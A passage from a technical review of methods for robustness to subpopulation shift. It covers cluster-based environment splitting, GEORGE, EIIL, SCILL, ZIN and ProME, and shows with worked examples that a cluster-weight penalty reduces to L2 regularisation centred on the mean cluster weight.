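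The problem grows with the number of features. With 2,048 features and a bias term, a linear classifier can normally separate any 2,049 photographs perfectly, whatever their labels, and an unregularised fit then has no finite weights. Casteels and Hellinckx had more data, an average of about 7,300 training photographs per pair of cat and dog clusters, but larger clusters can also be perfectly separable when the classes are easy to tell apart. Using fewer clusters reduces the noise but leaves more subpopulations mixed together.

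### Clustering each class separately

Casteels and Hellinckx ran k-means separately on the cat photographs and the dog photographs, then combined the clusters by number, cat cluster 1 with dog cluster 1 and so on. This guarantees that each pair contains both classes. Clustering all the photographs together might produce clusters made up almost entirely of cats or of dogs, with too little of the other class to fit a classifier.

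However, membership now depends on the label. Consider an input x whose nearest cat centre is number 1 and whose nearest dog centre is number 2. If it is a cat it goes into pair 1, and if it is a dog it goes into pair 2. Therefore

P(dog | x, pair 1) = 0 and P(dog | x, pair 2) = 1

even if such an input is equally likely to be a cat or a dog in the full data. This argument is also an addition to the paper, and follows from the procedure it describes.

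The pairing can create correlations that the full data do not contain. Suppose the data have 100 photographs each of indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs, and k-means divides each species by background.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 100 indoors | 100 outdoors |
| Dogs | 100 outdoors | 100 indoors |

In the full data, the background carries no information about the species. But a rule that predicts the species from the background can be always right in pair 1 and always wrong in pair 2, so the two cluster classifiers would give the background large weights with opposite signs. If k-means had numbered the dog clusters the other way round, the background would be constant within each pair and neither classifier could use it.

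The pairing can also make a useful feature look unstable. Suppose the cat clusters contain animals of around 3 kg and 6 kg, and the dog clusters animals of around 5 kg and 30 kg. If the small cats are paired with the large dogs and the large cats with the small dogs, the dogs are heavier in the first pair but lighter in the second. If small is paired with small and large with large, the dogs are heavier in both. Five cat clusters can be paired with five dog clusters in 120 ways, and arbitrary numbering picks one of them.

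How much P(y | x) changes depends on the task. If the features determine whether an animal is a cat or a dog, the probability is close to 0 or 1 and selection can hardly change it. The correlations between single features and the label still change, and the weights of a linear classifier that approximates the true rule can change too. The same applies to the test set, which Casteels and Hellinckx formed from one cat cluster and one dog cluster. They describe the result as covariate shift, but selection that depends on the label can also change P(y | x). Econometricians call the general problem sample selection bias. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) analyses how it affects several standard classifiers.

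*Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) avoids having to match cat clusters with dog clusters. Its method, GramClust, runs k-means on all images together and then divides each cluster by class, so the cat and dog groups from the same cluster are already paired. Cluster membership then depends only on the image, so the method is again limited to clusters that share one labelling rule.

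### The non-i.i.d. index and NICO

Casteels and Hellinckx motivate their method with a finding that even ImageNet, the large image collection on which ResNet-50 was trained, is not i.i.d. The finding comes from He, Shen and Cui (2019), in *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*. They define a non-i.i.d. index for each class C:

NI(C) = ‖(m_train − m_test) / σ‖

Here m_train and m_test are the class's average feature vectors in the training and test sets. The vector σ contains the standard deviation of each feature over both sets, and the division is feature by feature. The index is zero only if the two averages are identical.

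He and colleagues chose ten animal classes from ImageNet, picked one subclass at random for each (such as Labrador for dog), and trained a small convolutional network on them. They did this three times with different subclasses. The index was above zero for every class, and its correlation with the test error was 0.95.

A positive index does not by itself show a shift, because two random samples almost never have identical averages. He and colleagues also split their own dataset at random, and the index averaged 3.85 for animals and 3.20 for vehicles. They attribute these high values to the varied contexts and viewpoints in the photographs. Sampling variation alone would give only about √(50 · (1/800 + 1/200)), or 0.56, for 50 features (the size of the network's last hidden layer) and about 800 training and 200 test images per class. Overfitting is likely another cause. The features came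 from a network trained on the same training images, so they can differ systematically between those images and new ones. That would also help explain why the index was highest for the classes with the most test errors.

The dataset, NICO, is more directly useful for studying subpopulations because it records them. It has nearly 25,000 images in 19 classes of animals and vehicles, and each class has nine or ten labelled contexts, such as a dog on grass, on a beach or running. Researchers can use the contexts to create four levels of shift:

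- a random split;
- the same contexts in training and test data, but in different proportions;
- test contexts that are missing from the training data;
- training data in which the other classes appear in contexts where the target class appears only at test time.

For vehicles, a plain convolutional network classified 63.0% of test images correctly when the data were split randomly. Its accuracy fell to between 33.7% and 37.1% when none of the test contexts appeared in training, and it was lowest when one context dominated the training images. The average index rose from 3.20 to between 4.44 and 4.90.

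NICO's contexts differ from class to class, so building environments that span several classes again requires deciding which contexts to pair. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) introduces a successor dataset with 232,400 images in 80 classes. Ten contexts are common to all the classes, and each class has ten more of its own. The paper also measures covariate shift and concept shift separately. If errors count as 1 and correct answers as 0, and the classifier may be any function, the covariate measure is half the total absolute difference between the two input densities. The concept measure is the share of inputs on which the two labelling rules disagree. Two clusters from a joint k-means run share no inputs, so their covariate shift is 1, the maximum, and their concept shift is 0 if one labelling rule applies to the whole dataset.

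### GEORGE

Sohoni and colleagues used clustering for a related purpose. They wanted to raise a classifier's accuracy on its worst subclass, a hidden group within one class, when nobody has labelled the subclasses. Their method, GEORGE, takes its features from a network trained on the task itself:

1. Train a network on the ordinary class labels.
2. Take the values in its last hidden layer and reduce them to one or two dimensions.
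3. Cluster each class separately, trying 2 to 10 clusters and keeping the number with the best silhouette score.
4. For two-dimensional features, split each cluster into five and keep a part as a new cluster if its silhouette score improves and it is not too small.
5. Train a new network to minimise the loss on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

The fourth step is needed because k-means and similar methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were often the subclasses the network did badly on. GEORGE doesn't need to pair its clusters, because it compares their losses and never fits a classifier to a single cluster. Each cluster contains only one class, so GEORGE's clusters could not supply the cluster weights that Casteels and Hellinckx need.

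Sohoni and colleagues also give a reason for using the trained network's own features. If two subclasses have the same distribution in those features, the network must be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore implies that the features separate the subclasses to some degree.

They tested GEORGE on four datasets. In Waterbirds, 95% of water birds appear on water and 95% of land birds on land. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. The U-MNIST task is to tell whether a digit is below five, with 95% of the eights removed. The table gives the accuracy on the worst subclass, in per cent.

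| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Training with the true subclass labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| CelebA | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
| U-MNIST | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |

The gain on Waterbirds and CelebA was about 13 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 22 points applies to Waterbirds when the validation set, used to choose which version of the network to keep, contains more of the rare subclasses than the training set. On ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images, GEORGE did not clearly improve AUC.

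The clusters were nevertheless informative on ISIC. Many benign images contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. In 70% of the runs, the clustering also found a group of patch-free images in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, although the algorithm had no labels for patches or biopsies. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0.957 overall but only 0.875 when the benign images were restricted to those that had needed a biopsy.

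Sohoni and colleagues also tested GEORGE with pretrained features like those of Casteels and Hellinckx. They replaced the trained network's features with 2,048 features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large image collection, and clustered them with k-means. On CelebA, the share of blond men in the best-matching cluster rose from 14% to 93%, and accuracy on the worst subclass reached 87.3%. On the other three datasets, the pretrained features did worse than the trained network's own, and on the digits no cluster isolated the eights. The silhouette score was lower for the pretrained features on all four datasets, so using it to choose between the two sets of features would have led to the wrong choice on CelebA.

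### Methods since GEORGE

GEORGE is still used as a baseline, but newer methods score higher on the two best-known tests, Waterbirds and CelebA. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares it with ExMap, a 2024 method that clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influence a network's predictions. Like GEORGE, ExMap doesn't use subclass labels. Its worst-group accuracy is 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Garg and colleagues copied most of the figures in their comparison from earlier papers, so the methods did not all run under the same conditions.

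Other recent work uses clustering to find a classifier's weaknesses without retraining it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies a subgroup discovery algorithm to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts. The algorithm finds groups in the validation set, and the researchers compare the classifier's performance on the same groups in the test set. They argue recorded attributes such as age and sex often miss the main factors behind poor performance. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in medical images with incomplete records. It notes that methods for making a classifier robust across groups usually assume someone can already define the groups.

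Several methods use signals from the classifier instead of similarity between inputs. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty to find where it relies on spurious features. Garg and colleagues divide the examples of each class by whether the network classified them correctly, and report accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. GEORGE had already used a similar signal on the same two datasets, with lower accuracy. For these datasets, it reduced each image to a single number, its position relative to the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially amounts to picking out the examples that the network got wrong or nearly wrong.

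## Splitting by a model's errors, and what a valid split requires

Clusters formed from the inputs alone share one labelling rule, but groups formed using the labels may have different ones. The usual way to form such groups is to train a classifier and separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. If the classifier relies on the background, the examples it gets right are mostly cows on grass and camels on sand, and its errors are mostly cows on sand and camels on grass. The background's relation to the label then reverses between the groups. But if the classifier relies on the animal's shape, the shape's relation to the label reverses instead, and a method that selects for invariance will discard the shape.

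### Environment inference step by step

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm, EIIL. It looks for the two groups between which a reference model's predictions are least invariant. A model with output Φ(x) is invariant across groups e₁ and e₂ if, for every output value h,

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

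In words, among examples with the same score, the share of positives must be the same in both groups. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a reference model on all the data in the ordinary way, then keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example i a random starting value qᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to group 1.
3. For each group, measure how fast its loss would change if all the reference model's scores were multiplied by a factor slightly different from 1.
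4. Adjust the qᵢ to make the sum of these two rates, ignoring their signs, as large as possible.
5. Draw each example's group using its qᵢ, and train a new model from scratch with a method that needs groups, such as invariant risk minimisation.

A short calculation, not in the paper, shows why the fourth step finds errors. If there are two classes and the reference model gives example i a score sᵢ and a probability pᵢ, the derivative of the example's cross-entropy loss with respect to the factor, evaluated at 1, is (pᵢ − yᵢ)sᵢ. This is positive if the model misclassifies the example and negative if the classification is correct. Positive and negative terms cancel within a group, so the total is largest when all the errors are in one group and all the correctly classified examples are in the other.

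Creager and colleagues' main test uses coloured digits. The label is whether the digit is below five, but a random 25% of the labels are flipped, so a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, or 85% overall. Ordinary training therefore prefers colour, which agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test data. These percentages determine what happens when the reference model uses colour alone:

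| Group | Share of training data | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model correct | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| Reference model wrong | 15% | 0% | 75% |

Shape is equally reliable in both groups because the colours depend on the label, not the shape. The reliability of colour differs much more between these groups than between the original environments, where it was 90% and 80%.

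The next table gives test accuracy in per cent, for the worst group where the dataset has groups. The last column shows invariant risk minimisation with the original environments for the digits, and group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss, for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | EIIL | Training with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
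| Waterbirds | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

Creager and colleagues conclude that inferred groups can be better than the original environments. On the digits, however, the 2.9-point difference is about the size of the reported variation between runs (2.7 and 2.3 points). The method also still uses some group labels, because Creager and colleagues tuned every method on CivilComments, including ordinary training, using worst-group accuracy on validation data.

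### Dependence on the reference model

Creager and colleagues then varied the share of digits with flipped labels. Above 20%, EIIL matched or exceeded invariant risk minimisation with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than invariant risk minimisation but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, ordinary training did well and EIIL failed. With so few flipped labels, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model learns shape and the split makes shape look unstable. When the researchers replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

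The reference model's errors therefore have to come from relying on a spurious feature. On Waterbirds, partly trained reference models gave better groups than fully trained ones. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy features, such as background colour, early in training.

Such groups also cause problems for methods that compare weights. Colour predicts the label perfectly in the group of correctly classified digits, so an unregularised logistic regression fitted to that group has no finite weights. Casteels and Hellinckx's method could use such groups only if the separate fits were regularised, and the size of the colour weight would then depend on the strength of that regularisation.

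### Heterogeneous risk minimisation

EIIL splits the data once. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) alternates between splitting and learning, so that each can improve the other. It uses a mask M, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per feature. The features with a one, M ⊙ X, count as invariant, and the rest, (1 − M) ⊙ X, count as variant. Each round has three steps:

1. Divide the pooled data into groups using the features that currently count as variant.
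2. Learn an invariant predictor across these groups, which gives a new mask.
3. Treat every feature outside the new mask as variant in the next round.

If the mask improves, the variant features become more purely spurious, and the next groups differ more in their spurious correlations. The process can also go wrong, because a causal feature mistaken for a variant one in an early round will influence the next split. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the alternation to features learned by a neural network. Instead of a mask, it finds an invariant direction in the feature space and removes it from the similarity measure used for grouping.

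Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, point out that these methods assume spurious features differ more between clusters than causal features do. They used heterogeneous risk minimisation to predict house prices, training on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and testing on newer ones. Its mean squared error was 0.462, against 0.476 for ordinary training. On an artificial two-class task, its accuracy was about 50% in every setting, no better than guessing.

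### Falsity exposure

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions that groups must meet for invariance across them to remove spurious features. The analysis assumes that the causal features X_inv and the spurious features X_sp are independent given the label.

The falsity exposure condition is that no spurious feature that helps to predict the label may keep the same relation to it in all groups. In symbols, for every function h of the spurious features:

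if P(Y | h(X_sp), g) = P(Y | h(X_sp), g′) for all groups g and g′, then P(Y | h(X_sp)) = P(Y)

If a feature violates the condition, the best invariant predictor uses it alongside the causal features. Chen and colleagues prove that splitting by a model's errors can fail this way when there are two spurious features. To test this, they built a dataset of digits, each with a colour and a small black patch in one of two corners. In training, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the patch 70% and the shape 75%. All three are independent given the label.

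An ideal reference model always predicts the label that the colour suggests. Colour contributes log 9, or 2.20, to the log-odds, while shape and patch together contribute at most log 3 + log(7/3), or 1.95. The errors are therefore exactly the images whose colour disagrees with the label. These are the expected counts for 1,000 images, half with each label:

| Group and patch position | Label 0 | Label 1 | Share with label 1 |
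|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, top left | 135 | 315 | 70% |
| Correct, bottom right | 315 | 135 | 30% |
| Wrong, top left | 15 | 35 | 70% |
| Wrong, bottom right | 35 | 15 | 30% |

The split exposes colour, which is always right in one group and always wrong in the other. But a patch in the top left corner means a 70% chance of label 1 in both groups, so the patch looks invariant. A penalty on varying weights would also miss it, because a logistic regression on the patch alone gives it the same weight in each group, 2 · log(7/3), or 1.69.

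In the test data, colour and patch are unrelated to the label. An ideal classifier that used shape and patch would still choose the same class as one that used shape alone, because the weight on shape, log 3, is larger than the weight on the patch, log(7/3). Only its probabilities would be wrong. A real network does not learn shape perfectly, so the patch lowered its accuracy. When Chen and colleagues used the true colours to form the correct and wrong groups, test accuracy was 63.9%, against a best possible 75%. It was 70.2% with groups that also exposed the patch.

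### Label balance

The label balance condition requires the classes to have the same proportions in every group:

P(Y = y | g) / P(Y = y′ | g) = P(Y = y | g′) / P(Y = y′ | g′)

for all groups g and g′ and all classes y and y′ that occur in both. Chen and colleagues prove that, without label balance, a classifier that is invariant across the groups cannot also be free of spurious features.

For example, suppose that in every group, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have a long muzzle. Group A has 300 dogs and 100 cats, and group B has 100 dogs and 300 cats.

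| Group and muzzle | Dogs | Cats | Share of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, long | 240 | 20 | 92% |
| A, short | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| B, long | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| B, short | 20 | 240 | 8% |

An animal with a long muzzle has a 92% chance of being a dog in group A but only a 57% chance in group B. A method that requires these chances to be equal would reject muzzle length, even though dogs' muzzles are the same in both groups, and so are cats'. Weighting each example by P(y)/P(y | g) makes the chances equal. Dogs in A and cats in B get a weight of 2/3, and the others get a weight of 2. Each group then has a weighted total of 160 dogs and 40 cats with long muzzles, so 80% of the long-muzzled animals in each group are dogs.

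Methods that compare weights are less sensitive to this condition. In the unweighted table, muzzle length has a logistic regression weight of 2.77 in both groups, because class proportions affect only the bias term when the features are independent within each class. This observation is an addition to Chen and colleagues' argument, and it applies only if the penalty excludes the bias term.

This kind of imbalance occurs in real data. Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's splitting step to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The ratio of label 0 to label 1 was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other. Chen and colleagues say that the clusters of heterogeneous risk minimisation do not meet the condition either.

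### SCILL

Chen and colleagues' remedy, SCILL, also starts from a reference model that should depend only on spurious features. It then forms groups in which the model's score no longer predicts the label:

1. Put all the training examples in one group.
2. Compare the reference model's average log-odds for the two labels with a t-test.
3. If the t-statistic is above a threshold (10 in the main experiments), split the group at its median score and test each half in the same way.
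4. When no group needs splitting, weight every example by P(y)/P(y | g).
5. Train a new model on the weighted data with a penalty for differences between groups.

The weights are essential because groups formed from scores depend only on the input. As with k-means clusters, P(y | x, g) = P(y | x), so a classifier that uses every spurious feature is already invariant across them. Suppose now that the spurious features imply the same odds for every example in a group. Since causal and spurious features are independent given the label,

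P(y | x, g) ∝ P(x_inv | y) · P(y | g)

The weights replace P(y | g) with P(y), which leaves P(y | x_inv). With ideal groups, the weights therefore remove the spurious correlation even without a penalty. The paper does not include this derivation, but its experiments are consistent with it. On the digits with colour and patch, accuracy was 62.5% with the weights, 51.0% with the penalty but no weights, and 50.6% with ordinary training.

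The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Both EIIL and SCILL use invariant risk minimisation as the penalty. HANS is a test set for models trained on MNLI, where sentence pairs with many words in common usually have the label "entailment". HANS removes this correlation. The results depend on whether the researchers chose the settings with validation data that resembled the training set or the test set.

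| Method | Digits, training-like validation | Digits, test-like validation | HANS, training-like validation | HANS, test-like validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.6 | 54.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| EIIL | 50.6 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| SCILL | 62.5 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 68.7 |

SCILL beat EIIL in all four comparisons. Its accuracy on MNLI itself was 82.8%, against 84.1% for ordinary training. Forming groups may not have been necessary, since Chen and colleagues quote HANS scores of 69.2% and 69.1% for two earlier methods that use the same reference model without groups. Label balance alone did not help EIIL, which scored 63.9% on HANS with the weights added to its groups, slightly less than without them.

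### Why unlabelled mixed data are not enough

Both EIIL and SCILL depend on a reference model that has learned the spurious features. Lin and colleagues prove that the data alone cannot show whether it has. Their example has the same percentages as the coloured digits, here for 10,000 images:

| | Shape agrees with label | Shape disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with label | 6,375 | 2,125 |
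| Colour disagrees | 1,125 | 375 |

In one process that produces these counts, shape causes the label. The label follows the shape 75% of the time, and colour then follows the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In another process, colour causes the label. The label follows the colour 85% of the time, and shape then follows the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. If the environments are equally large, pooling them gives the same table for both processes. An algorithm given only the table must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one. The general theorem extends this to any such mixture, showing that another process always yields the same data but has different invariant features.

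Lin and colleagues built a second set of coloured digits in which colour is the cause of the label. In both test sets, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Method | Colour spurious | Shape spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation with known environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

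EIIL treats colour as spurious in both datasets because colour is the better predictor in both. Only the method with known environments did well on both.

The theorem doesn't make the two processes equally plausible. Anyone who knows how people read digits would expect shape to be the cause. But that knowledge comes from outside the data, so a method without environment labels has to build it in as an assumption. The same applies to Casteels and Hellinckx's clusters, which come only from the photographs and their labels.

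### Additional information that is enough

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses an extra variable Z recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A small network ρ assigns examples to groups on the basis of Z. The method chooses ρ to make the differences between groups as large as possible, and chooses the features to keep those differences small. Write H(Y | ·) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. For invariant features X_v, the variable Z must meet these conditions:

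- **Invariant features stay invariant.** For every possible ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v).
- **Every spurious feature varies somewhere.** For each spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed amount.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, such as that every feature adds information about the label, ZIN selects the right features when these conditions hold and fails without them. The condition on invariant features rules out any Z that directly causes the label or results from it. It also rules out using the label itself, or a freely chosen value for each example as in EIIL, because the groups could then reveal the label. Clusters of the inputs generally fail for a similar reason. For example, knowing that a photograph is in a cluster of green landscapes helps to predict "cow" even when the animal's shape is known.

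In an artificial task where the spurious correlation changed over time, ZIN used the time of each example and reached an average accuracy of 87.5%, close to the 87.6% of invariant risk minimisation with the true environments. Ordinary training reached 75.4% and EIIL 38.4%. In another task, models had to recognise smiling in photographs of faces, where smiling correlated with gender. ZIN did not receive the gender labels but could use other recorded attributes, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one attribute, its accuracy on the worst test group was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. This rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

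ZIN is less accurate when Z is poorly chosen. In one task, models trained on satellite data from other continents classified land cover in Africa. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z but 62.5% with climate, which itself helps to predict land cover. EIIL, which used neither, reached 64.8%. Lin and colleagues suggest that its reference model may have happened to learn the spurious features in this task.

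### ProME

ProME, from August 2026, splits the data by a signal from the network during its own training instead of from a separate reference model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, describe two stages:

1. Train the network briefly in the ordinary way, and compute a prototype for each class, the normalised average of its feature vectors.
2. Give each example a margin: its cosine similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to the prototype of the other class.
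3. Split the training data at the median margin, and continue training with penalties for differences between the halves.
4. Save several versions of the network along the way. For each one, freeze the features and fit a new last layer to validation data with group labels, giving every group equal weight.
5. Keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

The first three steps need no group labels. Splitting at the median makes the groups equal in size but weakens the contrast between them. In Waterbirds, 5% of training images have an unusual background. Even if all of them fall in the low-margin group, they make up only 10% of it, so the background still agrees with the label for 90% of images there and 100% in the other group. Wang and colleagues report that such images make up 68% of the low-margin group, but that number comes from a figure showing test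 images, where unusual backgrounds are much more common.

The full method scores highly. This table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. DFR refits only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, and XRM infers groups without group labels.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | to choose settings | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 76.3 |
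| XRM with group DRO | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 | 83.1 |
| DFR | to fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| ProME | to fit the last layer and choose settings | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

Wang and colleagues took the scores of the other methods from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Their own controlled runs on Waterbirds give better evidence about the split. They changed one element of the first stage at a time and measured worst-group accuracy before and after refitting the last layer.

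| Version | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Split by loss | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Split by margin from a separate, fixed network | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| Split by margin, no invariance penalty | 73.0 | 90.7 |

Before refitting, the penalty added about six points, and taking the margins from the network in training added about ten. After refitting, all four versions were within 1.3 points of one another, and the version without a penalty scored slightly higher than the standard one. Splitting by loss, which is close to splitting by errors, scored highest both before and after refitting. In a similar comparison on CivilComments, with shorter training, refitting reduced the spread from 10.0 points to 0.3.

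On Waterbirds, the accuracy after refitting depends heavily on the validation images with group labels. When Wang and colleagues kept ProME's features but refitted the last layer on group-balanced training data, where the smallest group has only 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 92.5% when the last layer was refitted on the validation images.

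## Pulling the weights towards those of each cluster

Casteels and Hellinckx fit their final classifier to all the training data by minimising

L(w) + α Σ_c ‖w − w_c‖²

The second term is the non-i.i.d. penalty. The cluster weights w_c stay fixed during this step, the hyperparameter α sets the penalty's strength, and the bias term is exempt. The penalty is meant to favour correlations present in every cluster. However, it is algebraically equivalent to L2 regularisation with a different centre, and the cluster weights affect the result only through their average.

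### The spread of the cluster weights drops out

Let K be the number of clusters and w̄ the mean of the cluster weights. Each difference w − w_c is the sum of w − w̄ and w̄ − w_c. Squaring it and adding up over the clusters gives

Σ_c ‖w − w_c‖² = K‖w − w̄‖² + 2(w − w̄)·Σ_c (w̄ − w_c) + Σ_c ‖w̄ − w_c‖²

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The last term measures the spread of the cluster weights and does not contain w. Therefore

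α Σ_c ‖w − w_c‖² = αK‖w − w̄‖² + constant

The constant raises the loss by the same amount for every w, so it cannot affect which w is best, whatever the loss function. This decomposition and the other calculations with the penalty in this section, including the worked example, are not in Casteels and Hellinckx's paper.

Ordinary L2 pulls the weights towards zero with strength λ, and the non-i.i.d. penalty pulls them towards w̄ with strength αK. If w̄ is zero, the two penalties are the same.

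L2 regularisation with a centre other than zero is an established technique. *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2014) calls it biased regularisation and lists uses in computer vision, language processing and the classification of electrical signals from muscles. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (van Wieringen and Binder, 2020) uses it to update a regression when new data arrive, with the old estimate as the centre. Van Wieringen and Binder also consider several old estimates at once, and show that the penalties towards each combine into a single penalty towards their weighted average. This is the same decomposition in a more general form. They would use the new data to choose the weights in that average, for example by cross-validation, whereas the non-i.i.d. penalty gives every cluster equal weight.

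In van Wieringen and Binder's method, the centre adds information from earlier data. Casteels and Hellinckx fit both the centre and the final classifier to the same photographs, so their penalty can only change how those photographs are used.

### From the pooled fit to the plain average

At the minimum of the penalised loss, the derivative is zero, which gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ = 2αK(w − w̄)

When α = 0, the right-hand side is zero and the solution is the pooled fit. When α is very large, w has to be close to w̄, so the final fit to the whole training set determines little more than the bias term.

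To see what happens in between, approximate each cluster's loss by a parabola around its minimum, ½h_c(w − w_c)² for a single weight. The curvature h_c measures how quickly the loss rises as the weight moves away from w_c. In logistic regression it is large for clusters with many examples, widely varying feature values and uncertain predictions. If the curvatures add up to 1, the pooled fit is Σ_c h_c w_c, and the penalised weight is

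w = Σ_c [(h_c + 2α) / (1 + 2αK)] · w_c

The penalty adds 2α to every cluster's share and rescales the shares to sum to 1. In this approximation, it is equivalent to giving clusters with little curvature more influence on the pooled fit, regardless of whether the clusters agree.

Economists face the same choice between two averages with panel data, which follow many people or firms over time. In *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels*, Pesaran and Yang (2023) write the usual pooled estimator as an average of individual fits weighted by curvature, and compare it with the "mean group" estimator, which is the plain average of those fits. With many individuals, the plain average approaches the true mean effect, but the pooled estimator does so only if the size of an individual's effect is unrelated to the curvature.

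For clusters, the difference between the two is

w_pool − w̄ = Σ_c (h_c − 1/K) w_c

This is zero whenever all clusters have the same curvature, however much their weights differ, so the penalty then has no effect at any α.

*Magging* (Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2014) simulates 50 recordings of a common signal. Each recording also contains noise and seven other frequencies, drawn at random from 100 candidates. The average of the 50 separate fits was identical to the pooled fit, and did not look much like the common signal. Adding a non-i.i.d. penalty to the least-squares loss would have given the same poor estimate for every α, because the pooled fit already minimised the penalty.

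### An example with three features

Suppose three clusters have shares of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 of the curvature for every feature. The loss is ½ Σ_c h_c‖w − w_c‖², so the features do not interact, and the bias term is zero. Feature A has the same weight in every cluster. Feature B's weight changes sign between clusters, and feature C's weight varies but stays positive.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
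| Cluster 1 (share 0.7) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cluster 2 (share 0.1) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Cluster 3 (share 0.2) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pooled fit | 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Plain average, w̄ | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Non-i.i.d. penalty, αK = 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| L2, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.15 |

At these settings, each penalised weight is halfway between the pooled fit and the centre of the penalty. L2 halves all three weights. The non-i.i.d. penalty halves B's weight, reduces C's by 17% and leaves A's unchanged.

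Suppose a positive example from a new subpopulation has A = 1, B = −1 and C = 0, so feature B now favours the wrong class. The L2 classifier wrongly gives it a negative score, 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, while the classifier trained with the non-i.i.d. penalty correctly gives it a positive one, 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. Increasing λ would not correct the L2 classifier's error, because here it shrinks all three weights by the same factor and the score keeps its sign. With the non-i.i.d. penalty, any αK above 0.1 makes the score positive.

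Now suppose C also points the wrong way, with C = −1. The scores are −1.25 for L2 and −1.5 for the non-i.i.d. penalty, so both classifiers fail. No value of α can correct this, because even w̄ gives a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The weight of C differs by a factor of six between clusters, but it is positive in all of them, so its average is positive.

Effects that change sign between clusters can therefore cancel, while effects that vary but keep their sign do not. But a change of sign does not guarantee cancelling. For example, a feature D with weights of 2, 6 and −5 in the three clusters has a plain average of 1 and a pooled fit of 1.4 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1. The non-i.i.d. penalty gives D a weight of 1 at every α, as it does for the stable feature A. Some other penalties use the spread of the cluster weights, and these would treat A and D differently.

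L2 only rescales the weight vector in this example, so it does not change the AUC. The non-i.i.d. penalty can change the AUC because it lowers the weight of B from 1.2 to 0.6 times that of A, and the weight of C from 2.3 to 1.9 times that of A.

### Combining the same fits differently

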